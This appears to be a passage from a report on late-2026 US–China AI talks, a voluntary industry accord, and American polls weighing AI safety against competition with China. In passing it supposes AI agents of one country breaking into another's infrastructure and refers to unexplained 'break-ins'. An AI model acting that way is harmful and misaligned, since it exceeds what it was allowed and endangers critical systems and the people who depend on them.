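On 25 September, the White House announced a regular US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's State Council published a similar text the next day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could matter if one country's agents broke into the other's infrastructure, because neither government has an obvious way to prove that such an attack was an accident. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was still not working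 by 16 November and that the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

On 29 September, Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord in Washington. According to El Balad, an Egyptian news site, the companies agreed to independent evaluations of their models and regular meetings on best practice, and the accord added no binding federal rules. Neither the evaluations nor the meetings limit how fast a company may develop AI.

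Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, and Trump told the wider summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this promise. He said the promise had nothing to do with competition. That may explain why they could agree on it, since each side can keep a person in charge of its weapons without giving up any of its position in the race.

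Trump also said that both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two governments were still competing hard. Just before the summit, the United States tightened its chip rules and signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine other countries. A Chinese spokesperson responded by criticising "closed, exclusive groupings".

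### What Americans told pollsters

Poll results on AI safety and competition with China depend heavily on the question. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked voters to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" in order "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal few people would oppose. In an earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, more people chose the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI as the greater danger than chose rapid American development.

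In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI regulation that might give China the lead. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still preferred stricter regulation. The break-ins had not yet become public, so they can't explain this result.

A Politico poll in September found that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were still split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). "A real possibility" could mean 1% or 40%, so people who gave the same answer may have had very different risks in mind. None of these polls repeated another's question, so they can't be used to measure how much public opinion changed over the summer.

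Other polls had separate questions about safety and China. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About 80% said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead, but 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China, so at least half of the respondents gave both answers. The two answers are consistent if people think the United States can slow down without losing, as ChinaTalk's analysis suggests. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents wanted to slow AI development but also to develop it faster than China.

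Many Americans do not believe that their country has a large enough lead in AI to slow down without falling behind. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. Only 12% chose the United States and 36% chose China, while 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead may expect a slowdown to put the United States further behind. Evidence about which country leads could change that person's view of a slowdown even if their opinions of China and of AI's dangers stayed the same.
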